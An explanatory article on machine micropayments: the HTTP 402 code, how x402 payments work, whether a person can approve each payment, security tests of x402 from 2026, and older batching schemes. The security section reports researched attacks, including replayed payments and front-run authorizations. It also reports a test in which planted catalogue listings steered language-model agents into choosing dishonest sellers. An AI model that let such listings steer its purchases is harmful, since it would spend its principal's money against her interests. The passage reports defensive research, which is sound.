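# Machine-to-machine micropayments and whether a person can approve each one

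## What machine micropayments are, and the question about approval

A machine micropayment is a payment, usually well under one US dollar, that one piece of software makes to another for a small input such as a data lookup, a generated image or a few seconds of computing power. Companies have let software place orders for decades, but mostly with sellers a person had already chosen and on accounts a person had opened. Protocols that appeared in 2025 and 2026 let a program buy from an unfamiliar seller, learning the price, paying and receiving the goods in one short exchange of messages. No person has to review a payment before the money moves, and it is unclear whether a person could review every one.

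Suppose a consultant asks a software agent to write a report on freight companies in northern Europe. An agent here is a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, including purchases. The consultant is its principal, the person or organisation it acts for and whose money it spends. The report requires 400 facts, such as company records, port traffic counts and exchange rates on particular days. Several sellers offer these facts through APIs, which let one program request something from another, and each request (an API call) costs one cent. The agent makes 400 payments and spends $4.00 in total.

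The money comes out of a wallet, software that holds the secret keys a payer uses to sign payments. The wallet usually holds a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency. These purchases commonly use USDC, which tracks the US dollar. Each payment moves a cent's worth of USDC from the consultant's wallet to a seller's and is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single bank has to keep the accounts. The network fee is what those computers charge for each entry. Visa, which commissioned a study of such payments with the blockchain data firm Artemis, puts the cost of settling a payment on newer blockchains at fractions of a cent.

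### HTTP status code 402

HTTP is the set of rules that browsers and other programs use to request things from web servers. A server opens each reply with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and x402, the older of the two payment protocols that Visa and Artemis studied, is named after it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402 with the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, and it has been in use since May 2025. According to Coinbase, the server answers a request with code 402 and a price, and the client then signs a payment and sends the request again.

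The 402 code was known by March 1994, when somebody on a mailing list for the web's early developers asked whether HTTP had any provision for document fees. Raggett (1994), in *Re: http hooks for payment for services?*, answered that the server sends 402 with header fields listing the charging schemes it accepts, and the client retries with a "ChargeTo" header. Secondary accounts tend to date the code to 1997. These include Visa's and Tews (2026), *402 "Payment Required"*, an American Enterprise Institute article that places the code in the original web specification. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (Fielding, 1997), the January 1997 specification of HTTP version 1.1, does include 402, but gives it a single sentence: "This code is reserved for future use."

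Two years later, the code was missing from HTTP/1.0. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Frystyk, 1996) set out that version in May 1996, and its list of codes, as reproduced in the online encyclopedia Connected, skips from 401 to 403. So 402 entered a numbered specification with a list of codes in 1997, and the entry included less than Raggett had described three years earlier.

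The original purpose of the 402 code is less certain than secondary accounts suggest. MDN's *402 Payment Required*, a reference page for web developers, says the code was meant for digital cash and micropayments. Earlier evidence suggests a broader purpose. Raggett was answering a question about fees for documents, and he was thinking about credit card details. Carvalho (2015), a developer who had built several paid pages using the code, asked Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, about its history. By his account, Berners-Lee had "scribbled down" 402 so that the web could carry both paid and unpaid content, and had thought it important enough to number it ahead of 403. This second-hand report dates from some twenty years after the event and does not mention very small sums.

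The 402 code came without a common method of payment. Under the 1997 specification, a server that returns 401, the code for a user who has not logged in, must include a header with a challenge, from which the client can work out what credentials to send. The 402 entry has no such requirement, so a program that receives the code can tell that it must pay but not how. Carvalho ran into this problem when he built his paid pages: "If payment is required, how does the client know what to do next?"

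Several people have proposed standard ways to use 402. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards, and a draft on its site is a proposal that binds nobody. One such draft, *HTTP-Payments*, described a standard payment request in the headers of a 402 reply, but it has expired. A newer one, *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), would require a server to return 402 with the same kind of challenge header that 401 carries, but for a payment. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, the official list, still includes 402, but according to MDN there is still no standard convention for its use. Some payment services return it when a payment has failed.

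Raggett also wrote that his outline "needs to be supplemented with a suitable authorization scheme". Neither he nor the 1997 specification settled whether a person or a program would decide to pay.

### Why cards do not fit

For most of the years since 1997 the price of a card payment alone would have ruled out the consultant's purchases. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, a large study of software agents that pay on blockchains, cite the standard US online rate of the payment processor Stripe: 2.9 per cent of the sum plus 30 cents. On a one-cent lookup the fee is

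0.029 × $0.01 + $0.30 = $0.30029,

or about thirty times the price. A seller who charged the consultant's card 400 times would take in $4.00 and owe about $120. On the same rate the fee swallows the whole payment at any price below about 31 cents, and it takes more than a tenth until the price reaches about $4.23. Stripe's rate is no oddity: Jin and colleagues point to a flat 30-cent charge in Visa's own US fee schedule for certain supermarket debit payments. Card payments also take one to three business days to settle, they add, which is slow for a seller who has no reason to trust the buyer.

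The fixed part of the fee is the same for each charge, however many calls the charge covers. One bill for all 400 lookups would cost the seller about 42 cents in fees, roughly a tenth of the total. That works if the agent buys everything in one place. If it spreads the lookups evenly over five sellers, each bills 80 cents, and their fees total about $1.62, or 40 per cent of what the consultant spent. Combined bills suit a buyer who returns often to the same seller, but an agent that picks its sellers as it goes may never return.

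Visa blames fixed card fees for the web's reliance on advertising. Fees were one obstacle to the micropayment schemes of the 1990s. Another was the effort buyers had to put into each tiny purchase, which bears more directly on approval. Visa argues that newer blockchains have made payments of between one cent and one dollar practical for the first time. However, a network fee of a fifth of a cent would still take 20 per cent of the payment for a one-cent lookup.

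### Two kinds of agent commerce

Visa and Artemis divide purchases by agents into two kinds. In what they call macro commerce, the agent acts for a person, for instance by booking a flight or managing a subscription. The sums are the size of ordinary consumer purchases, and cards handle them well. Micro commerce consists of small, frequent payments between pieces of software, usually well under a dollar and often for an API call or computing power.

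Micro commerce differs from a purchase such as a flight in what the money buys. A flight is something the principal wants and will recognise on a statement. A lookup is an input that the software uses up to get her something she wants, and she may not know that it was necessary or what a fair price for it would be. "Acting for a person" is a looser way to draw the line, because the consultant's agent also acts for a person and its lookups are plainly micro commerce.

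Visa expects both kinds to occur within a single task. An agent might buy 60 fare lookups at a cent each and then a $300 ticket. A traveller who takes two flights a month can easily confirm every ticket. The 60 lookups are harder to confirm, and the question here is only about micro commerce of that sort. However, a bad lookup can affect the larger purchase too, because it wastes a cent and can also put the wrong ticket in front of the traveller for approval.

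### Approving each payment and approving a budget

Two arrangements go by the name of "approval", and much of the disagreement about machine payments comes from running them together.

Per-payment approval means that a person looks at each payment and permits or refuses it before the money moves. The consultant would have to answer 400 prompts, each with a seller, a price and a description of the data. Standing approval means that a person permits a class or a budget of payments in advance, and the software then makes them without asking again. The consultant might allow up to $5 for business data, at no more than two cents a lookup, until midnight. The number of payments made under one human decision (payments per approval) would be 1 with per-payment approval and 400 with standing approval.

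Some cases are close to the border between standing and per-payment approval. If the consultant requires the agent to ask about anything over a dollar, she has kept per-payment approval above a dollar and given standing approval for the rest. If the agent itemises all 400 lookups and she accepts the list with one click, that is standing approval, since one decision covers 400 payments, although it is far more exact than a budget. If she reads the list the next morning, after the agent has paid, she has reviewed the payments but not approved them.

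Each x402 payment carries its own signed authorization, the message that permits a given sum to move from payer to seller, but a program with access to the wallet's keys can sign it with nobody present. A ledger of individually signed payments is therefore no evidence that a person approved any of them. Developers can technically require a person to approve each payment before it is signed, at least at low volumes. Jin and colleagues studied how projects that build agents with wallets respond to faults reported by users and developers, and found that some handle authorization failures by adding permission or confirmation gates and by keeping the power to sign separate from the rest of the agent.

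The reason to have a person approve each payment is that someone has to be accountable for the money. Visa raises the case of an agent that buys the wrong thing, or whose spending a malicious prompt redirects, and finds no settled answer on whether the principal, the seller, the model's developer or the firm operating the agent is to blame. A person asked to approve the payment would at least have had a chance to stop it.

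### The question

Visa also writes of agents that transact thousands of times an hour. At that rate, it seems that nobody could approve each payment. To be tested against evidence, that claim must specify the size, number and speed of payments at which approving each one becomes impossible rather than merely burdensome, and whether anything forces payments to take that form.

Approving each payment is impractical but possible. If the consultant spends ten seconds on each prompt, her 400 approvals take about 67 minutes, which is far too long for $4.00 of data, but she could still do it. An organisation could also hire people to approve its payments, though this would be wasteful for such small amounts.

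At 3,600 payments an hour, one person working without breaks has one second for each, too little time to read a seller's name and a price and think about either. Whether that makes approval impossible depends on whether the agent can wait. An agent buying freight statistics can pause for an answer and only finish later, but when a price quote expires in a few seconds, the purchase fails unless approval comes in time.

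The number of payments a person has to approve depends partly on how sellers charge. The consultant's 400 lookups need not mean 400 payments, because a seller could bill monthly, sell prepaid credit or offer the whole set for one price. Card fees long pushed sellers towards such arrangements. Blockchain settlement makes a separate payment for each call affordable but not necessary, and Coinbase describes x402 as leaving sellers free to choose how they charge. The consultant could have faced five decisions instead of 400, one for each seller.

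## How an x402 payment works, step by step

Each x402 payment follows the same short exchange between three programs, however the sellers divide up the consultant's 400 lookups. The client acts for the buyer, and in this case is the consultant's agent, which has access to her wallet. The server holds the data. The facilitator is a service that checks the client's payment for the server, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. Sellers can do this themselves, but most payments go through a few facilitator companies, the largest of which is Coinbase.

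The message formats come from *x402 Specification v2*, the current version of the standard. Take one lookup, a company record that costs one cent.

### The request and the quote

The agent requests the record much as a browser requests a page. The request carries no payment, so the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The terms are in a header named PAYMENT-REQUIRED, which PayAI, a facilitator company, describes as structured text in base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters. Version 1 of the protocol put the terms in the body of the reply and named the headers used in later steps X-PAYMENT and X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE. *Support for x402 protocol v2*, Verges's notice to users of thirdweb's developer tools, lists the changes. Security researchers mostly still use the older names.

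The decoded header contains the address of the record, an optional description and one or more ways to pay. Each way to pay specifies a scheme (the method of charging), a network, an amount, a token, the seller's wallet address and a time limit for completing the payment. For instance, a server might accept USDC on two networks, and the client picks one where its wallet has funds. The specification's example is a one-cent price for market data, with a limit of 60 seconds.

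### The signed authorization

The client then writes an authorization and signs it with the wallet's secret key. On Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, the authorization has six fields and follows EIP-3009, a 2020 proposal for Ethereum tokens. EIP-3009 lets a token holder permit a transfer by signing a message, without submitting anything to the blockchain herself.

| Field | Meaning | Value for the company record |
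|---|---|---|
| from | The payer's wallet address | The consultant's wallet |
| to | The payee's wallet address | The seller's wallet |
| value | The amount, in the token's smallest unit | 10,000 |
| validAfter | The time from which the authorization works | The time of signing |
| validBefore | The time at which it expires | About a minute later |
| nonce | A random 32-byte number for one use only | A new number for each payment |

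USDC has six decimal places, so its smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar, and one cent is

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units.

The consultant's whole $4.00 is 4,000,000 units, and a seller could in principle charge as little as a ten-thousandth of a cent.

The two times limit the damage from a lost or stolen authorization by restricting when it can be used. In the specification's example they are 65 seconds apart. The nonce stops anyone from collecting the same payment twice. The token's contract, a program on the blockchain that keeps everyone's balances, records the nonces each payer has used and rejects a repeat. Because the nonces are random rather than sequential, the agent can sign all 400 authorizations at once and facilitators can submit them in any order.

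The signature also ties the payment to one token contract on one network, so nobody can take an authorization for USDC on Base and use it on another chain. The signature does not cover what the money buys. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* that the address of the purchased item is sent alongside the signed message, and call the result a "floating authorization". It resembles a cheque with a payee, a sum, an expiry date and a serial number but no memo line. Anyone holding the authorization can submit it, but the money goes only to the named payee.

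### Check, delivery and settlement

The client repeats its request with the authorization and signature in a header named PAYMENT-SIGNATURE. The server forwards them to the facilitator, which checks that the signature is genuine, the wallet holds enough of the token, the amount covers the price, the time falls within the permitted window and the fields match the server's terms. Before any money moves, the facilitator also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.

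If the payment passes, the server prepares the record and tells the facilitator to settle. To settle, the facilitator calls the USDC contract's transferWithAuthorization function, which moves 10,000 units from the consultant's wallet to the seller's and marks the nonce as used. The server then sends code 200 with the record and a receipt. According to Fireblocks, a digital-asset infrastructure company, the receipt is in the PAYMENT-RESPONSE header and contains the network, the payer and the blockchain transaction ID. Polygon, which runs facilitators for its own blockchain, counts two round trips between client and server. A client that already knows the price can avoid one of them by paying with its first request.

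Sellers can change the order of these steps. A server can send the record only after settlement, which is safer, or send it as soon as the check succeeds and settle afterwards, which is faster. The developers left this choice open on purpose, and x402's introductory notes list the "Ability to trade off speed of response for guarantee of payment". The choice matters because a blockchain network can drop its latest block of entries and replace it with another, though this becomes less likely with each block that follows.

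Payments can also fail. The notes to an x402 library on Hex, a registry of software packages, list code 400 for a malformed payment, 500 for a failure at the facilitator and 402 again for a failed check or settlement. An agent gets a 402 both when it has not paid and when its payment has failed, so a badly written client could mistake the second 402 for a new price and sign another payment. x402's documentation describes an optional payment identifier that lets a client retry without paying twice.

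### Why the buyer pays no network fee

Whoever submits a transaction to a blockchain normally pays the fee in the network's own currency. If the consultant's agent submitted its own payments, it would need a stock of that currency as well as USDC, and someone would have to keep it topped up. EIP-3009 lets the agent sign an authorization without submitting it. The USDC contract accepts a valid authorization from any submitter, so the facilitator can submit it and pay the fee.

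On Solana, the other main network for x402, the client signs a complete transfer transaction that names the facilitator as the fee payer. The facilitator adds its own signature last, so the buyer again needs only the token she is spending.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, measured 119 million x402 transactions on Base and Solana and put the total fees at over $202,000, an average of about a sixth of a cent per transaction. A facilitator has to recover the fees from sellers or absorb them, so its operator has a reason to turn away payments that will fail or are worth less than the fee. By Wang and colleagues' count, facilitators had spent about $5,800 on submissions that failed.

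### Fixed prices and ceilings

Under the "exact" scheme, the client signs for a precise amount, which works when the seller knows the price beforehand, as with a company record. The cost of text from a language model depends on how much the model writes, so some sellers use the "upto" scheme for such purchases. As Ling and colleagues describe it, the client signs for a maximum, the server does the work, and the seller then takes any sum up to that maximum. If the consultant's agent authorizes five cents for a summary of a shipping report and the summary comes to 1.3 cents, the seller takes 13,000 units out of a permitted 50,000.

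The consultant could approve the price of an exact payment, but only a ceiling for an upto payment, because nobody knows the price until the work is done. One upto signature can also cover several purchases. In the service that Ling and colleagues tested, the seller could deduct from the signed allowance repeatedly, and the deductions had no nonces of their own, so what looked like a single payment was a small standing approval.

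Few sellers offer upto. Ling and colleagues found that 99.6 per cent of sellers in Coinbase's registry of paid services accepted only exact payments. The specification also mentions a "deferred" scheme, in which settlement comes later.

### Where a person could be asked

A developer could stop the exchange at several points and ask a person.

| Moment | What the person could see | What a refusal would do |
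|---|---|---|
| Before the request | The seller and the purpose, and the price if the agent knows it | Prevent the request |
| After the 402 reply | Price, token, network, payee and the seller's description | Prevent the payment at no cost |
| At the signature | The six fields, plus whatever the wallet's software adds | Prevent the payment at no cost |
| After signing, before the retry | The same | Keep the authorization back, though any copy works until it expires |
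| Between check and settlement | Only what the seller or facilitator chooses to pass on | Stop the transfer, if they agree to wait |
| After the receipt | The record and the transaction's identifier | Nothing, because the payment is effectively irreversible |

The best time for the consultant to decide is after the 402 reply and before the signature. By then the agent knows the price, she has committed nothing, and the authorization's expiry time has not been set, so it cannot run out while she reads. If the agent signed first and asked afterwards, she would have about a minute to decide. If the price quote goes stale, the agent only has to repeat its request. However, a client that pays with its first request never receives a quote, so a developer who wants to catch every payment has to ask for approval at the signing step.

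The protocol does not prompt a person to approve a payment. The specification places "Client-side budget management" outside its scope and leaves spending controls for agents to whoever builds the client. The facilitator checks only the signed message, the wallet's balance and the state of the blockchain, so a signature can pass whether a person considered the payment or a program signed it automatically.

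A principal who wants to approve each payment must therefore set this up in her own wallet. The simplest way is to keep the key on a device that signs only when she taps it. Another is to use a contract wallet, a program on the blockchain with its own rule for which signatures count. The consultant could require a signature from a key on her phone as well as the agent's, and the wallet would then refuse any payment without hers, even if the agent malfunctioned. Nine of the 15 facilitators that Wang and colleagues tested accepted signatures from contract wallets. The facilitator would still learn only that the signature was valid, not what rule the wallet applied.

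### Security tests in 2026

A person who approves a payment expects it to buy the item she saw, and only once. In 2026, three research teams tested whether x402 payments work that way.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent over 25,000 payment requests through a test system on local blockchains and on Base Sepolia, a practice network whose tokens have no value. They also probed four public services that settle on Base Sepolia and audited three software kits, one of them Coinbase's. Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's four official kits, used their own shop to test its facilitator on the real Base network, and tested thirdweb's service for AI-generated text on the Arbitrum network. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators on Base and Solana that together handle 99 per cent of observed x402 transactions. All three teams reported the faults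 to the companies concerned.

Most of the faults let a buyer obtain something without paying, for example when a server delivers after the check and the settlement then fails. Li and colleagues modelled a blockchain that drops a recent entry 5 per cent of the time. They assumed that rate, and saw no entry dropped on the practice network. With a delay added between facilitator and server, 5.18 per cent of deliveries went unpaid. Unpaid deliveries became too rare to detect when the server waited for further blocks, but three blocks took a median of 6 seconds and twelve took 25. The team recommends waiting for at least three blocks on purchases below a dollar. A six-second wait for a one-cent record is not much shorter than the ten seconds a person might spend on an approval prompt.

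Wang and colleagues found a more ordinary cause of unpaid deliveries: facilitators approved payments that could not settle. The researchers judged that buyers could exploit this at 12 of the 15 facilitators, but confirmed it end to end at only two. Of the 31 vulnerabilities they reported, they confirmed six directly and inferred the other 25 from facilitators' behaviour, because a full test would have harmed shops or drained facilitators' funds. They propose that sellers deliver only after settlement succeeds, and undo any work done in the meantime if it fails.

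One payment can also buy several deliveries. The blockchain accepts each nonce only once, but a server that keeps no record of past payments may deliver the goods each time it receives the same payment. In Li and colleagues' strongest test against a public service, one payment produced 248 deliveries and a single settlement. Using Coinbase's facilitator on the real network, Ling and colleagues got two deliveries for one payment in 3 of 50 rounds. They also cite a public report in which four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of settlement. Both teams propose that the server or the facilitator mark a payment as claimed before anything is delivered.

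Web caches, which store copies of replies to serve to later visitors, can also serve paid content to visitors who haven't paid. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the paid content when caching was on and the server's replies didn't forbid it. None did when the server marked its replies as not to be stored.

Upto payments exposed sellers to proportionally larger losses. Ling and colleagues sent 50 requests to thirdweb's service on an allowance of one cent. The service delivered about 4.7 cents' worth of text and collected about a tenth of a cent. A seller can prevent this by having the facilitator hold the maximum before work starts and refund what is left over, or by settling in instalments as the text is produced. Ling and colleagues tested a set of defences that included instalments. None of 500 attacks succeeded, and the defences added about 28 milliseconds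 per request.

They also prove that one pricing problem has no complete solution. Some language models produce hidden "thinking" text before they answer, and this costs the seller money although the buyer never sees it. Suppose that the same visible answer can cost the seller anything from C_min to C_max, and that the seller charges a price P based only on the visible text. An honest buyer whose request was cheap pays P / C_min times its cost. A buyer who provokes as much hidden work as possible costs the seller C_max / P times what he pays. Multiplying the two gives

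(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min.

The price cancels out, so lowering one ratio always raises the other. If hidden work can multiply the cost by nine, the best compromise is to charge three times the lowest cost. Honest buyers then pay triple the lowest cost, and the worst buyer costs the seller triple what that buyer pays. For ten commercial models, Ling and colleagues estimate that a buyer could manipulate costs by factors of 35 to 3,213, though these estimates rest partly on published research rather than their own measurements.

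The buyer loses when a payment goes through without service. Anyone who sees an EIP-3009 authorization on its way to the server can submit it first. The money still reaches the seller, but the facilitator's attempt fails because the nonce has already been used, and the server treats the request as unpaid. Li and colleagues produced this outcome on the practice network, where the payer lost 0.0001 test USDC and received another 402. The consultant could carefully approve a payment and still lose her cent this way, and her agent might then ask her to approve a second one.

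Li and colleagues propose that the payer's signature specify the facilitator, so that the contract can reject any other submitter. Ling and colleagues note that x402's "exact" scheme requires the open transfer function, even though EIP-3009 already warns against using it when another program submits the payment and recommends a restricted one instead.

The signed message has no memo line to show what the payment is for, so a signature for one item can also unlock a different item at the same price. This happened in all 100 rounds of a test by Ling and colleagues. None of Coinbase's four kits had an adequate check against it, and 38 per cent of the web hosts in Coinbase's registry offered several items at one price. The researchers treat this mainly as a problem for sellers, because a buyer could evade their limits on stock or access. It also weakens approval. If the consultant approved a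 company record, the same signature could have fetched a port traffic count, and the signed message would not show which one she had agreed to. The proposed fix is to include a digest of the full request in what the payer signs.

Facilitators are at risk because they pay the fees. Fourteen of the 15 that Wang and colleagues tested failed to reject some payments that were worthless or could not settle. An attacker could make three of them pay for costly extra operations, and could have taken funds belonging to one of the busiest. Wang and colleagues recommend capping fees, allowing only a fixed list of operations, and repeating the checks just before settlement.

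Another weakness arises before any payment, when an agent looks for a seller in a catalogue. Li and colleagues tested whether a dishonest seller could win business there with a well-written listing. They planted one such listing in each of 12 categories and had three language models choose a seller. Depending on the model, the planted seller won between 68.8 and 71.8 per cent of the choices. Five false sellers per category with ordinary, realistic listings together won 60.2 per cent. The researchers recommend that catalogue operators verify listings and limit duplicates. Approving each payment would be a weak defence, because the name, price and description in the approval prompt would all come from the dishonest seller.

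### Who governs x402

A seller can fix its caching or keep a record of past payments on its own, but changing the signed message requires agreement among wallets, sellers and facilitators. They can now seek that agreement through the x402 Foundation. According to API Evangelist, a site that tracks API standards, Erik Reppel, Nemil Dalal and Dan Kim wrote the protocol that Coinbase released on 6 May 2025. Coinbase has since handed x402 to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. On 14 July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the transfer was complete and that the x402 Foundation was operating with 40 members.

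The members at that date included the card companies Visa, Mastercard and American Express and the payment processors Stripe, Adyen and Fiserv. They also included Amazon Web Services, Google, Cloudflare, Shopify, the USDC issuer Circle and several blockchain organisations.

Member companies can also develop other payment protocols. Ling and colleagues list competing or overlapping ones from several members: the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. The Linux Foundation presents x402 as a standard for cards as well as stablecoins. The current specification allows for ordinary currencies and bank networks, but the "exact" scheme, the only one it describes in detail, covers only blockchain token transfers.

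## Settling many small payments together

Under x402's "exact" scheme every purchase is a separate entry on the blockchain, and the fee for that entry sets a floor under the price a seller can sensibly charge. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a study of payment records rather than of attacks, identified 136,708,672 x402 settlements on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They estimated the network fees at $355,583, so one settlement cost about

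$355,583 / 136,708,672 = $0.0026,

or roughly a quarter of a cent. A call priced at a tenth of a cent would cost more than twice its own price to settle.

The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 39 transactions on one day in June 2026, and the researchers give a range of $96,000 to $554,000. Their second estimate, based on 612 transactions from different facilitators and months, was $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent per transaction. The second figure is probably more accurate, because fees were lower in the busiest months, November and December 2025, than on the June day. Wang and colleagues' average for Base and Solana, a sixth of a cent, is between the two estimates. Even at the lower estimate, the fee on a $0.001 call is slightly more than the price.

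The network charges for computation, so the fee is the same whether a transfer carries a tenth of a cent or a thousand dollars. In the June sample, a settlement used about 86,288 units of computation, at 0.0098 billionths of an ether each (ether is Ethereum's currency, and Base uses it for fees). With ether at $3,000, that comes to a quarter of a cent. Settling the consultant's 400 one-cent lookups individually would cost $1.04 at the higher estimate and 42 cents at the lower, which is about the cost of one card charge for the whole $4.00.

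The busiest facilitator on Base pays these network fees, and on 1 January 2026 it began charging for each settlement. A facilitator could spread the network fee by packing several payments into one transaction, but Ling and colleagues counted only 1.015 settlements per transaction. In the other ways around the floor, the buyer promises to pay first and the money moves later.

### A chain of hashed tokens

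In 1996, before stablecoins existed, Rivest and Shamir proposed a scheme for small payments in *PayWord and MicroMint*. The buyer signs once and then pays with a series of numbers that take very little computation to check. The scheme relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the input.

Suppose the consultant buys all 400 lookups from one seller. Her software picks a random number, w_400, and hashes it repeatedly to produce a chain:

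w_i = h(w_(i+1)), for i = 399, 398, ..., 0.

The last value, w_0, is the root of the chain. The software signs a commitment containing the root, the seller's name and the date, and sends it to the seller. For the first lookup, the software reveals w_1. The seller hashes w_1, gets w_0 and knows that the token is genuine. For the second lookup, the software reveals w_2, and so on. The seller cannot make up the next token, because that would require running the hash function backwards.

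At the end of the day the seller sends only the commitment and the last token, w_400, to a broker, a company that holds the buyer's account. The broker hashes w_400 four hundred times, gets w_0, and transfers $4.00 to the seller. A buyer can also pay seven cents at once by skipping ahead seven tokens.

Rivest and Shamir mainly wanted to save computation. By their estimate, a typical workstation of the time could sign two messages or compute 20,000 hashes per second. They accepted small losses, comparing a user who loses a payment to someone who loses a nickel in a candy machine. They also noted that a PayWord payment does not specify the item it is for. x402 authorizations also lack this information.

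Each PayWord chain works with only one seller. If the consultant's agent buys one lookup from each of 400 sellers, it has to sign 400 commitments, and the broker has to process 400 redemptions of one cent each. PayWord saves money only when the buyer makes repeated purchases from the same seller.

### Payments by lottery

A lottery can group payments across sellers. Rivest (1997), in *Electronic Lottery Tickets as Micropayments*, proposed that a buyer pay one cent by handing over a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth $10. The ticket's expected value is

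0.001 × $10 + 0.999 × $0 = $0.01.

Only winning tickets go to the bank, so it processes about one payment in a thousand, even when the payments are to different sellers. To keep the draw fair, the seller first picks a secret random number and sends the buyer its hash. The buyer then writes a three-digit number on the ticket and signs it. The ticket wins if this number matches the last three digits of the secret. The buyer does not know the secret when choosing a number, and the seller cannot change it afterwards because a different secret would not match the hash.

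The average is exact but the actual bill varies. Over n tickets the buyer expects to pay n cents, with a standard deviation of

$10 × √(n × 0.001 × 0.999).

For 10,000 tickets, the expected bill is $100 and the standard deviation is about $32. Rivest calculated that a buyer of that many tickets has less than a 3 per cent chance of paying under $50 and less than a 0.4 per cent chance of paying over $200. The consultant buys only 400 tickets, too few for her bill to be reliably close to the average. She has a 67 per cent chance of paying nothing, a 27 per cent chance of paying $10 and a 6 per cent chance of paying $20 or more. Her $5 limit would be useless, since the smallest possible bill above zero is $10.

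*Micropayments Revisited* (Rivest and Micali, 2002) moves the risk of overpaying by chance from the buyer to the bank. The buyer numbers her one-cent cheques in order. When a cheque wins, the bank pays the seller $10 but charges the buyer only for the cheques written since the last winner. If cheques 340 and 1,940 win, the sellers receive $20.00 in total, and the buyer pays $3.40 and then $16.00. She never pays more than the face value of the cheques she has written, and the bank's gains and losses even out over many buyers. A buyer who uses the same number twice faces a heavy penalty.

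Rivest and Micali also removed the opening exchange of messages. In their scheme, a cheque wins if the hash of the seller's digital signature on it ends in the right digits. The buyer cannot predict that signature, and the seller can prove the win to the bank.

*A Survey of Probabilistic Micropayment Schemes* reports that Peppercoin, a commercial system built on Micali and Rivest's work, appeared in 2004, but that neither it nor any other implementation of probabilistic micropayments saw significant adoption. *Micropayments for Decentralized Currencies* points out that these schemes also need a bank that everyone trusts. Blockchain payments are meant to work without one.

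### Payment channels and L402

A payment channel replaces the trusted bank with a deposit. The buyer locks up money on a blockchain for one seller. She then pays by signing messages off the blockchain, each for a higher running total. The seller can submit the latest message at any time to collect that total, and the buyer gets back whatever is left. As with PayWord, the seller doesn't need to submit the earlier messages.

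The best-known channels belong to the Lightning Network, which runs on top of Bitcoin. It links channels together, so a buyer can pay a seller through several channels even if the two share no direct channel. L402, an older relative of x402, uses Lightning to charge for web requests. Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper (2025), in *Towards Multi-Agent Economies*, describe it as combining Lightning payments with macaroons, which are credentials similar to web cookies but able to contain conditions on their own use. A seller could issue a macaroon that unlocks company records until midnight, so that a single payment covers many requests, whereas an x402 "exact" payment is meant to cover only one.

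### Deferred and batch settlement in x402

The x402 developers have worked on both credit and deposits. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues proposed the "deferred" scheme in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, for Cloudflare's service that charges web crawlers by the page. The server's 402 reply includes an identifier and a link to its terms, and the crawler repeats its request with a signed commitment to pay. The server checks the signature against a published key and delivers the page without using a blockchain. It can add up the commitments and collect by card, bank account or stablecoin, for instance once a day. No deposit backs the signature, so the seller is giving credit and has to know whom to bill.

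Batch settlement uses a deposit. Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues (2026) announced batch settlement on 11 May in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*, and x402's developers' guide, *Batch Settlement*, sets out the steps. The buyer's client signs a deposit into escrow, a contract that holds the money, and the facilitator submits it. Each request then carries a voucher, a signed message that states the total the seller may claim so far. The consultant's first voucher would be for one cent, her second for two cents and her last for $4.00. The server checks only the signature before it delivers.

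Later the seller claims the latest vouchers from many buyers in one transaction and moves the money to its own wallet in another. Unused deposits go back to the buyers. If a seller disappears, the buyer can withdraw her deposit after a delay, which is one day in the guide's example, so sellers have to claim what they are owed before then. The price of each request is a maximum, as in the "upto" scheme.

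### Sessions in the Machine Payments Protocol

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, is also built on the 402 code. It accepts cards and Lightning payments as well as stablecoins, according to Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments*. A buyer can pay a one-off charge for a single call or use a session for continuous use. Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares a session to a petrol pump that puts a hold on a card, meters the fuel and charges the final amount. The buyer opens the session with a deposit, signs a voucher for each unit of service and closes the session when finished. According to Tempo, this takes two blockchain transactions, one to open and one to close, whether the buyer signs 10 vouchers or 10,000.

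The units sold can be extremely small. MPP's developers' guide, *Sessions*, gives the example of a $10 deposit for text from a language model, priced at $0.000025 per token (a fragment of a word). That deposit covers 400,000 tokens, and the client could sign a separate voucher for each. The server can check a voucher in microseconds.

A session takes at least two transactions, and the buyer adds another each time she tops up the deposit. The server can also collect partway through, on a schedule that the buyer never sees. The guide's sample schedule triggers a settlement after $10 of spending, 10,000 units or 60 seconds, whichever comes first. If the agent finishes without closing the session, the deposit stays locked until the channel expires or someone closes it another way.

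### 10,000 calls at a tenth of a cent

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls to one seller at $0.001 each, for a total of $10.00. The agent deposits $10.00 once, and the seller collects only at the end. Suppose also that the fee for a blockchain transaction is $0.0026, the higher estimate for Base, and that opening or closing a session costs the same as an ordinary settlement.

Settled singly: 10,000 × $0.0026 = $26.00.

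Settled in one session: 2 × $0.0026 = $0.0052.

The fees come to 260 per cent of the purchases if the agent settles each call separately, and about 0.05 per cent if it settles them together in a session. At the lower estimate of about $0.00105 per transaction, separate settlement costs $10.50 and the session costs a fifth of a cent. Separate settlement costs the same percentage of the price however many calls the agent makes, while the session's fees become a smaller percentage of the total with every call.

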